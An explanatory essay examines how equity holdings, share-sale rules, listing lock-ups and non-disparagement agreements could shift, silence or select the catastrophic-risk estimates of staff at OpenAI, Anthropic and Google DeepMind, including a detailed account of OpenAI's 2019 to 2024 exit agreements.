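# Equity stakes and non-disparagement agreements as pressures on AI lab staff who judge catastrophic risk

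## What AI lab staff own, what they sign, and how either could affect a risk estimate

Companies that build advanced AI systems pay their staff partly in equity, an ownership interest in the company. Some have also asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the employer. Both practices exist in other industries, but they attract attention at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) because the staff who hold equity are also among the best-informed judges of whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. An engineer who has watched tests of an unreleased model knows things that a university professor does not, but she may also own shares that would lose much of their value if a government halted the work. When Anthropic joined the stock market in November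 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) relayed an estimate that the company's roughly 5,300 employees held $232 billion between them.

Does a stake like that change what staff believe about catastrophic risk? Or do the stake and the contracts change only what staff say?

### From grant to cash

Petra, an imaginary employee, joins an AI company that is still private, so ordinary investors cannot buy its shares. The company grants her equity, meaning it promises her a fixed amount, say 4,800 stock units. She comes to own the units gradually as they vest, typically over four years, which in her case means 100 units a month. She loses any unvested units when she leaves.

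Startups usually add a vesting cliff, a minimum time in the job before any equity vests. Under the common one-year cliff, the first 25% of the package vests only after a year. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes this cliff as a decades-old device for keeping staff. Petra would get nothing if she left in month eleven, but 1,200 units if she waited one more month. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would drop it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that the aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity vested. As a side effect, someone who leaves in month three after a quarrel with management over safety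 now keeps some equity.

AI lab staff can hold several forms of equity. A share is part ownership of the company. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price set in advance (the exercise price), so the holder gains whatever the share is worth above that price. For early staff, the gain can be nearly the whole value of the share. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives an average exercise price of $2.89 for Anthropic's outstanding options, and the company went public at $83 a share. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of Anthropic's units had two conditions, four years of service and the regulatory step that opens a stock-market listing, so holders of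 those units needed the listing to happen. OpenAI formerly gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are a claim on future profits rather than ordinary shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, also provides for a special class of employee shares that vote on a few matters but carry no economic rights, so they are not equity in the sense that matters here.

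Even vested equity is hard to turn into cash while a company is private, because its shares have no public market. Staff can sell some of their shares in a tender offer, a sale organised by investors or the company itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing one early in 2026, and Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI was planning its own that June, partly to ease its staff's need for cash. Whoever organises the sale sets the terms. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback at Anthropic in which only people with at least two years at the company could take part, and they could sell no more than 20% of their shares, up to $2 million each. A private company therefore has some control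 over when its staff can get cash for their equity.

A public listing, or initial public offering, puts a company's shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has not listed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that it would not do so that year, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Google DeepMind's staff don't have to wait for a listing, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, has long traded publicly. Alphabet's share price depends on search advertising as well as on AI.

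A stock market listing does not let staff sell all their shares at once. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after the offering (Financial Express, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*), customarily 180 days (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*). Anthropic set a staged lock-up instead. Eligible staff could sell 10% of their holdings from the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 annual results, while its seven co-founders must hold most of theirs for up to a year. Afterwards most employees may sell only through preset trading plans. Under these plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, sellers commit in writing, at least 30 days ahead (60 for many employees), to a number of shares, a price and a date.

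Suppose Petra's company has listed on similar terms, and she learns on a Monday that its new model has failed a safety test. Her trading plan does not let her bring a sale forward, so she holds her stake through the weeks when her judgment of that test counts, and she can watch its value move every day. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day and fell by as much as 10% in early trading the next. Unvested equity gives Petra a reason to stay in the job. Vested equity that she still holds gives her a reason to want the price up, whether or not she stays. Equity she has already sold gives her neither reason, though she may still feel grateful to the company for what she gained.

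### What staff sign

People often use "NDA" for any contract that keeps a former employee quiet. Three documents hide under the word, and they restrict different things. The actual limits depend on the wording and on the law, which overrides some promises of this sort, but the basic differences look like this:

| Document | What Petra promises | A sentence it forbids | A sentence it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
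| Non-disclosure agreement | Not to reveal confidential information | "In an internal test, the unreleased model helped plan a cyberattack." | "I think this company takes reckless risks." |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Not to criticise the company, even with true and public facts | "The safety report they published last week is careless." | "The company employs about 2,000 people." |
| Release of claims | Not to sue the company | "I am taking the company to court over my dismissal." | "I think this company takes reckless risks, and I have told a newspaper so." |

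A single signature can cover several agreements, which makes them easy to confuse. A company may offer a departing employee money in exchange for a release of claims, and the same document may contain a non-disparagement clause. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described an OpenAI exit agreement that combined non-disclosure with a lifelong ban on criticism and put employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). Taking back vested equity is called a clawback, and the threat of one makes silence a condition of keeping money that employees thought they had already earned.

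None of these documents mentions probabilities. If Petra leaves and announces that she sees a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe, a non-disclosure agreement normally won't stop her, because the number reveals no trade secret. But it will keep her from sharing the test results behind her estimate, and without them listeners may reasonably dismiss it. The effect of a non-disparagement agreement is less clear. Saying that AI in general carries a 15% risk criticises nobody in particular, but saying the same of her old employer's next model plainly criticises the company. A former employee who has a lot to lose and doesn't want to find out in court which statements are allowed will probably avoid anything close to criticism.

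### Two places where the number appears

A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, within a stated period. Two people's estimates can differ without conflicting if they cover different periods or events. For example, if Petra says 15% by 2100 and a colleague says 5% by 2035, they may not disagree.

Staff sometimes give a risk estimate as private individuals, in an interview, a blog post or an anonymous survey. Nobody can check the estimate soon and nothing happens automatically, but it influences what the public and politicians think insiders believe.

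The other setting is inside the company, where Petra may help write a risk report or advise on whether to release a model. A risk report describes what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of anyone's control, and whether the safeguards are adequate. Here she usually judges a narrower question than the probability of extinction, such as whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her view becomes part of a joint conclusion, and outsiders see only that conclusion.

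Equity could affect public statements and internal risk judgments differently. One engineer's interview will hardly move the share price, whereas a delayed release might. Suppose the company holds back any model with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If Petra's estimate slides from 1.2% to 0.8%, the decision changes. The same 0.4-point slide in a survey answer, from 15% to 14.6%, would go unnoticed. Non-disparagement agreements mostly affect what staff say publicly. A promise not to criticise the company to outsiders does not stop Petra from objecting in a meeting, though she may hold back there for other reasons.

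### Shift, silence and selection

Suppose Petra works at an AI company. If she had no stake in any AI company and had signed no contract, she would put the chance of catastrophe this century at 15% and say so. But the public hears 5% from staff at her company. This could happen in at least three ways.

In the first case, Petra has come to believe 5%. This is a shift, meaning a change in what a person privately believes, caused by what they stand to gain or lose. She is not lying. The likely mechanism is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one has reason to want. She reads a reassuring paper once and accepts it, but she reads an alarming paper three times looking for a mistake, and usually finds one.

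Silence here means saying something other than what one believes, or saying nothing. Petra still believes the risk is 15%, but she tells an interviewer it is 5%, says she is "cautiously optimistic", or declines the interview. A non-disparagement agreement may cause this, but so may unvested equity or the wish to keep her job and her friends.

Selection is a difference between staff and outsiders that comes from who joins, stays or answers, with no change in anyone's view. Suppose the five people on Petra's team estimate the risk at 15%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, an average of 7%. If Petra, who gave the 15% estimate, resigns, the average of the remaining four is 5%, though all five still believe and say what they did before.

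A missing survey answer can count as silence or selection, depending on its cause. It is silence if Petra skips the survey because she fears for her equity, and selection if she skips it because she was on holiday or had already left the lab.

Petra's estimate could also fall from 15% to 5% for good reasons. She may have joined the company and seen that its safety methods work better than she had thought. From outside, this looks the same as a shift caused by pressure, so a gap between staff and outsiders proves little by itself. Some pressures may also push estimates up. Talk of danger can make a product sound powerful, and some people join these companies because they are worried and want to help.

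The idea that a personal stake can shift people's judgment is old and intuitive. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He calls the conflict of interest "unquestionable", which is hard to dispute, but he doesn't measure whether or how far it changes their judgment. He also draws a parallel with oil companies, which he says dismissed worries about the climate "despite knowing better". That describes people concealing what they believe, which is closer to silence than to a shift in judgment.

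His list of motives includes prestige, funding and future opportunities, and he adds that the prospect of machines that outdo humans may threaten people's sense of self-worth. A professor with no shares has most of these motives too, so comparing lab staff with academics will not isolate the effect of equity.

### Why one remedy will not do

Suppose Petra's company cancels every non-disparagement agreement. If she believes the risk is 15% and only the agreement kept her from saying so, she soon says it publicly. If her belief has shifted to 5%, she sincerely says 5%. An anonymous survey has the same limit, because it protects people who are hiding a view but can't recover a view they no longer hold. Ending the agreements may not even end the silence, since staff would still have unvested equity and want good references.

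The obvious remedy for shift is to separate the judge from the money. Petra could sell her shares, where the rules allow, although it is unclear whether a belief formed over three years of ownership would reverse once she sold. Or the company could give some decisions to people who never had a stake. Anthropic has done an indirect version of this. It describes a trust, intended to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees, that can elect a majority of its board, though the trustees choose directors rather than assess models. The arrangement suggests that its designers took the influence of money seriously, but it doesn't show how strong that influence is. One drawback of the remedy is that people with no stake in a lab tend not to have worked in one, and they know less.

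Neither remedy corrects for selection. Petra's resignation lowered her team's average risk estimate even though no contract was involved and no one changed their mind. The way to correct for this is to ask her, the others who left, and those who turned the job down for their estimates.

The sizes of the two effects are unknown at the outset and may differ. Petra's private estimate might fall from 15% to 14% while her public one falls to 5%, in which case letting staff speak freely would recover almost all of the drop. If her private estimate instead fell to 6%, letting them speak would recover only one point. Both effects might also be small, with most of the difference between insiders and outsiders due to who takes these jobs and what they learn there.

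## How much money is at stake and when staff receive it

Between December 2024 and August 2026, current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $20 billion of their equity in tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total at $14 billion in June 2026, before the last of these sales. Each sale gave staff cash but also set a new price for the shares they kept, and that price kept rising.

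### What staff have sold

In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity at $210 a share, which valued the company at $157 billion. About 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*). OpenAI then had more than 2,000 employees, so at least four in five of them could not sell in this offer.

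Reports of OpenAI's 2025 share sales give two valuations, $300 billion and $500 billion, because there were two sales. In August, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that SoftBank had just bought $1 billion of staff shares at the lower valuation and that a group of investors was negotiating a much larger purchase at the higher one. The larger sale closed in October. Press reports put it at $6.6 billion and said that more than 600 people sold shares, about 75 of them at the maximum of $30 million. The average was roughly $11 million, but those 75 people received about $2.25 billion in total, so the rest averaged closer to $8 million.

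In August 2026, OpenAI itself, without outside investors, bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*.

Anthropic's largest sale before its listing came in April 2026, when selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. The price was $25.91 a share, the same as in the February funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. (The $350 billion in earlier reports of the plan probably leaves out the money that the round itself brought in.)

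| Sale | Valuation | Amount | Limits on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | up to $1.6 billion | Stock units more than two years old; $10 million each |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | $300 billion | $1 billion | Not public |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Two years at the company; $30 million each |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $380 billion | $4.66 billion | Selected shareholders only |
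| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | almost $7 billion | Not public |

Employees who sold Anthropic shares early missed large gains. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the price as $5.61 a share in March 2025, $14.10 that September and $58.90 in May 2026. Anyone who sold in the April tender offer got less than half of what investors paid a month later. The sellers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, so even the people with the best view of the company sold too early. An employee who has seen colleagues miss out this way has a reason to keep her shares, and the longer she keeps them, the more of her wealth depends on the company.

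### What staff still hold

The options that Anthropic had granted were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders must pay to exercise them. Holders could already exercise $50.1 billion of that, and the remaining $48.1 billion or so was unvested. The unvested options average about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people who worked there in September. The distribution is surely very uneven, and IBTimes UK points out that nobody outside the company can work out individual holdings from the filing.

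Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had been there for 21 months or less. On an ordinary four-year schedule, none of these recent hires could have vested more than 44% of a first grant, so most of the people now judging Anthropic's models would forfeit more than half of that grant by resigning. Some resign anyway, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left before his equity vested, in September 2026, with a public warning about AI.

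Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders planned to sell a little over 3.3 million shares in the listing and keep about 3.2% of the company's main class of shares, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. At the final price of $83, each would receive around $280 million in cash and keep more than 98% of their stake, worth about $20 billion.

The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are revocable and not legally binding. Anthropic matches other staff's gifts to charity. For people with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later, it donates one share for each vested share they give. Matching staff gifts in August 2026 cost the company $2 billion in shares.

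A pledge removes part of the selfish motive for wanting a high share price, since a founder who keeps the promise gains only a fifth of any rise. But the charity gains the other four-fifths, so a founder who expects that money to save lives has a generous reason to want the price to rise. That reason can also bias judgment, and it may be easier to give in to than greed because it doesn't feel like a conflict of interest. Shares that a charity has already received and sold don't create this pressure, since the proceeds no longer depend on anything the donor does.

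Google DeepMind's staff hold publicly traded Alphabet stock, so they don't need the company to arrange a sale and decide who can take part. Because search advertising also supports Alphabet's share price, an Alphabet employee with as much wealth in shares as an OpenAI employee can have far less of it depend on a single model release. That difference shrinks as investors come to value Alphabet for its AI.

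### Who decides when shares become cash

OpenAI's two-year rules kept its newest staff from selling equity. The December 2024 sale was open only to people with stock units from before December 2022, which excluded nearly everyone who had joined after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. A recent hire who was worried about the technology could leave, but could not sell equity while still employed and then speak out without putting that money at risk.

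OpenAI also gave current staff priority over former staff. If holders wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, eligible current employees could still sell the full $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. According to Goldman's account, even these rules were looser than before. In earlier sales OpenAI had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors, and until 2024 it could threaten to exclude departing staff. In June 2024 it told employees that current and former staff would participate equally, which is hard to reconcile with the priority it gave current staff six months later.

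The company's control over when staff can sell matters more for those who hold options. SmartAsset gives the example of an option to buy shares at $10 each when they are now worth $50. With one common type of option, the $40 difference counts as income in the year the holder exercises it. Someone with 10,000 of these options would need $100,000 to buy the shares and would owe tax on $400,000, with no market where they could sell the shares. The tax bill grows as the share price rises. That employee would in practice depend on the next tender offer, and the company decides when it happens.

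This pressure is easy to overstate, because a company that barred critics from a share sale would risk a lawsuit and bad press, and OpenAI changed its rules after criticism. But even without a rule against speaking out, an employee can notice that the people she might criticise also run the sale.

### Petra before and after a sale

Petra, the imaginary employee from earlier, has been at her company for three years. She has 4,800 stock units worth $2,500 each, of which 3,600 have vested. That gives her $9 million in vested stock and $3 million in unvested stock, and she has $500,000 in savings. Leaving tax aside, 96% of her wealth depends on the company.

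If the company lets her sell 20% of her vested equity, as in Anthropic's 2025 buyback, she can sell $1.8 million. If it instead sets a $10 million cap with no percentage limit, as in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, she can sell all $9 million.

| | Company equity | Savings | Share of wealth that depends on the company | Loss if the share price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | $12.0 million | $0.5 million | 96% | $6.0 million |
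| After selling 20% of vested equity | $10.2 million | $2.3 million | 82% | $5.1 million |
| After selling all vested equity | $3.0 million | $9.5 million | 24% | $1.5 million |
| After selling 20%, then the price doubles | $20.4 million | $2.3 million | 90% | $10.2 million |

The small sale barely changes her position, and if the share price then doubles, she has more to lose from bad news than before she sold anything. Anthropic's share price rose almost fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing, so a doubling within a year is plausible. Only the large sale takes most of her money out of the company's reach, and even then she would lose $3 million of unvested equity by resigning.

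On the other hand, Petra now has $2.3 million in cash. With $500,000 she might have felt unable to quit over a safety dispute, but with $2.3 million she can live for years without a salary. The small sale may therefore do a lot to end her silence, even though her financial interest in an optimistic answer has hardly changed. It is much less clear whether the sale would counteract any shift in her beliefs.

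A colleague at Google DeepMind who holds $12 million of Alphabet stock would lose $1.2 million if a halt to the lab's work cut Alphabet's price by 10% (a guess, for illustration). That is a fifth of what Petra would lose before any sale if the same news halved her company's price.

### Going public

After a company lists on the stock market, it can no longer choose who sells through a tender offer, but Anthropic's listing came with a timetable for when shareholders can sell. On the second full trading day after the 2026 annual results, staff and others will be able to sell up to 1.7 billion shares. That is about one and a half times as many as the company and its co-founders sold in the offering, based on figures in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The founders may sell up to 29% of their holdings from mid-2027 at the latest.

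A fixed sale date gives staff a reason to care about the share price in a particular week. If Petra must decide in early January whether a model is safe to release, and she can sell 35% of her shares at the end of the month, a delay could cost her money by lowering the price just before she sells. She has this reason to hurry even if nobody asks her to. Anthropic's share price was already volatile without any safety news, falling from $111.50 at the first opening to $88.30 at the close of the second day.

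Teresa Greenip, a financial adviser quoted in Mint, says Anthropic's preset trading plans could make it easier for executives to talk to staff about sensitive matters, because an employee who hears bad news cannot immediately sell shares in response. Companies that worry about insider trading have a reason to share bad news with few people, but more people inside a lab ought to hear about a failed safety test.

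US law also limits a company's publicity while its registration is pending, so that investors rely on the official prospectus rather than on promotion. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June 2026 in a few sentences, under a rule for such notices, and its October announcement is nearly as brief. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* attributes the cautious wording to these restrictions. During those months, the company's lawyers may forbid a staff member to describe an unreleased model, even if that person never signed a non-disparagement agreement. But the rules leave room for talk of danger in general. Dario Amodei publicly called for a coordinated slowdown in September, between the two filings.

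Reporters who saw a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September said it warned of "existential risks to humanity", and 80 of its 261 pages were about risk (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The public version of 26 October has 93 pages on risk out of 335 (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). That section contains 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

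The prospectus's warning is only weak evidence that money has not bent the company's judgment. Investors have put in $81 billion, and companies that sell shares have to tell buyers what could go wrong. A thorough list protects them if investors later sue, so the financial incentive here favours a longer list of warnings. The key sentence is also hedged. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside the company and elsewhere had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. It gave no probability and did not say how many staff were concerned. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* argues that the document plays the danger down "quite a lot", treating existential risk briefly and most safety failures as routine. So the same text can look alarming compared with other companies'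 filings but reassuring compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say.

OpenAI, by contrast, has delayed going public for now. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but in September Altman told *Fortune* that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given safety concerns, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Is in Talks for a New Funding Round* (2026). Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, a report on the August buyback, had already raised the possibility of a listing in 2027. OpenAI is putting off a large payday and giving safety as the reason, although it was also seeking private money at a valuation above $1 trillion. The delay means its staff still get cash through share sales that OpenAI arranges or approves.

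### The revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, before any of these sales, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The dismissal put in doubt a tender offer that investors were preparing, which would let staff sell equity at a valuation of about $86 billion. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back in less than a week, most of the directors left, and the sale went ahead some months later.

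Money could plausibly explain why staff signed. Many signatories were weeks away from selling equity, and the sale depended on the company staying intact. But other motives explain it just as well. Many staff admired Altman, the board had explained almost nothing, and staff could see their colleagues signing. Some believed that OpenAI's collapse would be bad for the world. Microsoft had said it would match their pay, which reduced what they would lose by leaving, though it isn't clear that this would have replaced the equity they were about to sell.

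These motives are hard to separate using the available evidence. If money drove the letter, employees who were about to sell equity should have signed more often than those who had nothing to sell yet. But at most about 70 people did not sign, which leaves very few to compare, and OpenAI has not published who held what. Even a clear difference would be ambiguous, because the employees with the most vested equity had also worked with Altman the longest. The letter was also about who should run the company, not how likely a catastrophe was, so a signature is not direct evidence of anyone's risk estimate.

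One remedy for biased judgment is to give the decision to people with no financial stake, as OpenAI had done. Its independent directors held no equity and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed him, but within a week employees, who did hold equity, had made that decision impossible to sustain.

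## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2019 to 2024

To keep their vested equity, employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had made this promise. The 700 or so employees who threatened to resign in November 2023 would have faced these terms. Most of them probably didn't know this, because the people who had already signed weren't free to tell them. The terms became public in May 2024, after a departing researcher refused to sign and the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the documents for Vox.

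### What a departing employee received

OpenAI managed its staff equity through a holding company. On 22 May 2024, Vox published parts of the holding company's incorporation documents. Under one clause, former employees lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days.

A commenter in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* pointed out that the only warning staff had before they left was a line in the employment contract under which anyone who refused to sign a general release would lose vested units. A general release is normally just a release of claims, so someone who read that line on her first day would have expected to give up only the right to sue.

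When she left, a letter repeated the 60-day condition over the signatures of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel. The agreement itself, which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed for OpenAI, went well beyond a release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post, reproduced the key clauses, which come to this:

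- She may not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- She must keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever".
- She may not interfere with the company's relations with its staff, founders, suppliers or investors.
- If she breaks the promise of secrecy or of non-disparagement, she is liable for all the damage OpenAI suffers.

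In return she got only the vested units she had already earned. Piper (2024) first described the agreement on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and added that a person who signed and later broke it could also lose the equity.

A signer could still have stated a risk estimate, as long as she didn't blame OpenAI or describe the tests behind the estimate, but the secrecy clause kept her from explaining why she said no more. Anyone who knows that former staff may not criticise the company will read nothing into their silence, but others may take it for approval. Suppose 100 people leave, 30 of them have serious worries about safety, and 20 of those 30 would speak up if they were free to, but only one does under the agreement. An outsider who has never heard of the agreement sees one complaint per hundred departures and concludes that insiders are mostly content.

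The 60 days shrank to seven in two cases that Vox reviewed. When one employee asked for another week to have the papers checked, an OpenAI representative answered that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a commentary on the affair, recounts a conversation with someone who drafts such agreements for a living and had set out to defend OpenAI's as mostly standard practice. Even this person thought seven days indefensible and said that 21 was closer to normal. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when people pushed.

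A court might well have thrown the agreement out. The commenter in the attorneys thread argued that a contract needs both sides to have agreed to the same thing, and that one side can't add new terms without offering something new in return. The agreement seems to fail both tests, because it hid a lifelong ban on criticism inside a "release" and offered in return only units the employee already owned. The commenter hadn't seen the contracts or looked into Californian law, so this is an argument from general principles. It would also have been little help to an employee with a week to decide, because the only way to find out was to refuse, risk the money and sue.

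### Why the power to block a sale matters

One former employee refused the first agreement and looked for a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead wrote that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it arranged as a private company. The holding company's documents gave it absolute discretion over who could join such sales and let it cut to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

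Because OpenAI was private, excluding a critic from its equity sales could make her stake nearly useless, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

Blocking a former employee from selling units is also easier than cancelling the units. A cancellation takes property, leaves a record and invites a lawsuit, whereas the company can leave a name off the list of sellers without announcing it. It can do so at each new sale, so a former employee who has kept quiet for three years still has something to lose in the fourth.

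Suppose Petra's 3,600 vested units are worth $9 million at the latest price. She thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing a critical article would get her excluded from future sales, and that units she can't sell would still be worth half as much to her, because the company might go public one day. Publishing would then cost her an expected $450,000, even though she would keep all her units. If she expects a few hundred readers, she may well not write the article.

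A record of zero clawbacks proves little about whether the clause was harmless or effective. If every departing employee signs and stays quiet, the company never has to cancel a unit or stop anyone from selling.

OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Mowshowitz objected that this assurance covers where people work but not what they have signed. Some signers didn't know about the threat to their equity, so it couldn't deter them. One, who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had almost certainly never considered that OpenAI might block a sale. They had sold all their equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest, and would have sold sooner if OpenAI had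 held sales more often. OpenAI had not let them donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo said he quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time ...". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally at least as capable as people. He did not sign the exit agreement. On a discussion forum, *simeon_c's Shortform* proposed that donors reimburse part of what this had cost him. Kokotajlo replied there that the equity he was giving up was hard to value, but would probably have been at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He added that they were doing fine.

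He wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was prepared to lose most of his wealth for the right to give his opinion, even though the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining would still stop him from revealing the confidential facts behind it.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. On 23 May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the holder had signed an exit agreement, which covers his case. A later commenter in the same thread wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI into giving his units back. Mowshowitz also wrote that Kokotajlo would keep them, but wasn't sure OpenAI would let him sell. Refusing to sign may therefore have cost him little, but he couldn't have known that at the time.

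Mowshowitz's claim that everyone signed until Kokotajlo is too strong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that several people said they had never signed, and at least one had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had no leverage over that person. Kokotajlo stood out because he refused with a great deal at stake and said so publicly.

His choice doesn't show how the signers would have behaved without the agreement. One reader of Mowshowitz's commentary called the signers greedy, and another asked whether anyone would pay millions for the right to post critical remarks that hardly anybody would read. The second reader has a good point. An employee with no complaint would sign at once, and so might an employee with a mild one. The number of signers is therefore an upper limit on the number of people the agreement silenced, and the true number could be far lower.

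### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised the next day, 18 May. Kwon then wrote to staff, and Vox published the documents on 22 May.

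| What the company's leaders said | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Altman did not know that the exit papers threatened vested equity | The holding company's documents, with clauses for cancelling units, bear three signatures, all Altman's, dated 10 April 2023 |
| Kwon: the provision dated from 2019, and the team caught it about a month before the story broke | Kwon's own signature is on a letter stating the 60-day condition, and exit papers from 29 April 2024 still used such terms |
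| Altman: OpenAI never clawed back vested equity | No known cancellation, but written warnings that refusing to sign could cost employees their equity or their chance to sell it |

Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that OpenAI's chief executive signed without knowing about the clause, because lawyers wouldn't add a clause of this kind without consulting their client. The signature alone doesn't prove that he read it. Mowshowitz also quotes the argument that a shrewd strategist would never have knowingly left the contracts in place, since they were certain to leak and cause a scandal. He gives this little weight, and he has a point, because the agreements stayed secret for about five years and might have stayed secret for longer without Kokotajlo.

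OpenAI was still sending out the old terms on 29 April 2024, although by its own account it had already noticed the problem. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI claimed to have noticed it in February and to have started on a fix in April, while Kwon wrote that the company discovered it around the middle of April. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't answer directly.

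An employee with seven days to sign faced the same threat whether or not Altman had read the exit papers. What he knew matters more to a former employee deciding whether to trust the promise that it won't happen again.

### Whom the May 2024 memo released

On 23 May OpenAI sent a memo to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the clauses, and NBC Los Angeles described the memo more fully. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the holder had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce bans on criticizing the company or soliciting (roughly, poaching) its staff or clients, and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

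The promise stayed in force only where it was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the former employee. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably those who had left to lead Anthropic. If she is right, some of the best-informed judges of OpenAI's safety, who now lead a rival company, may still be unable to criticise OpenAI.

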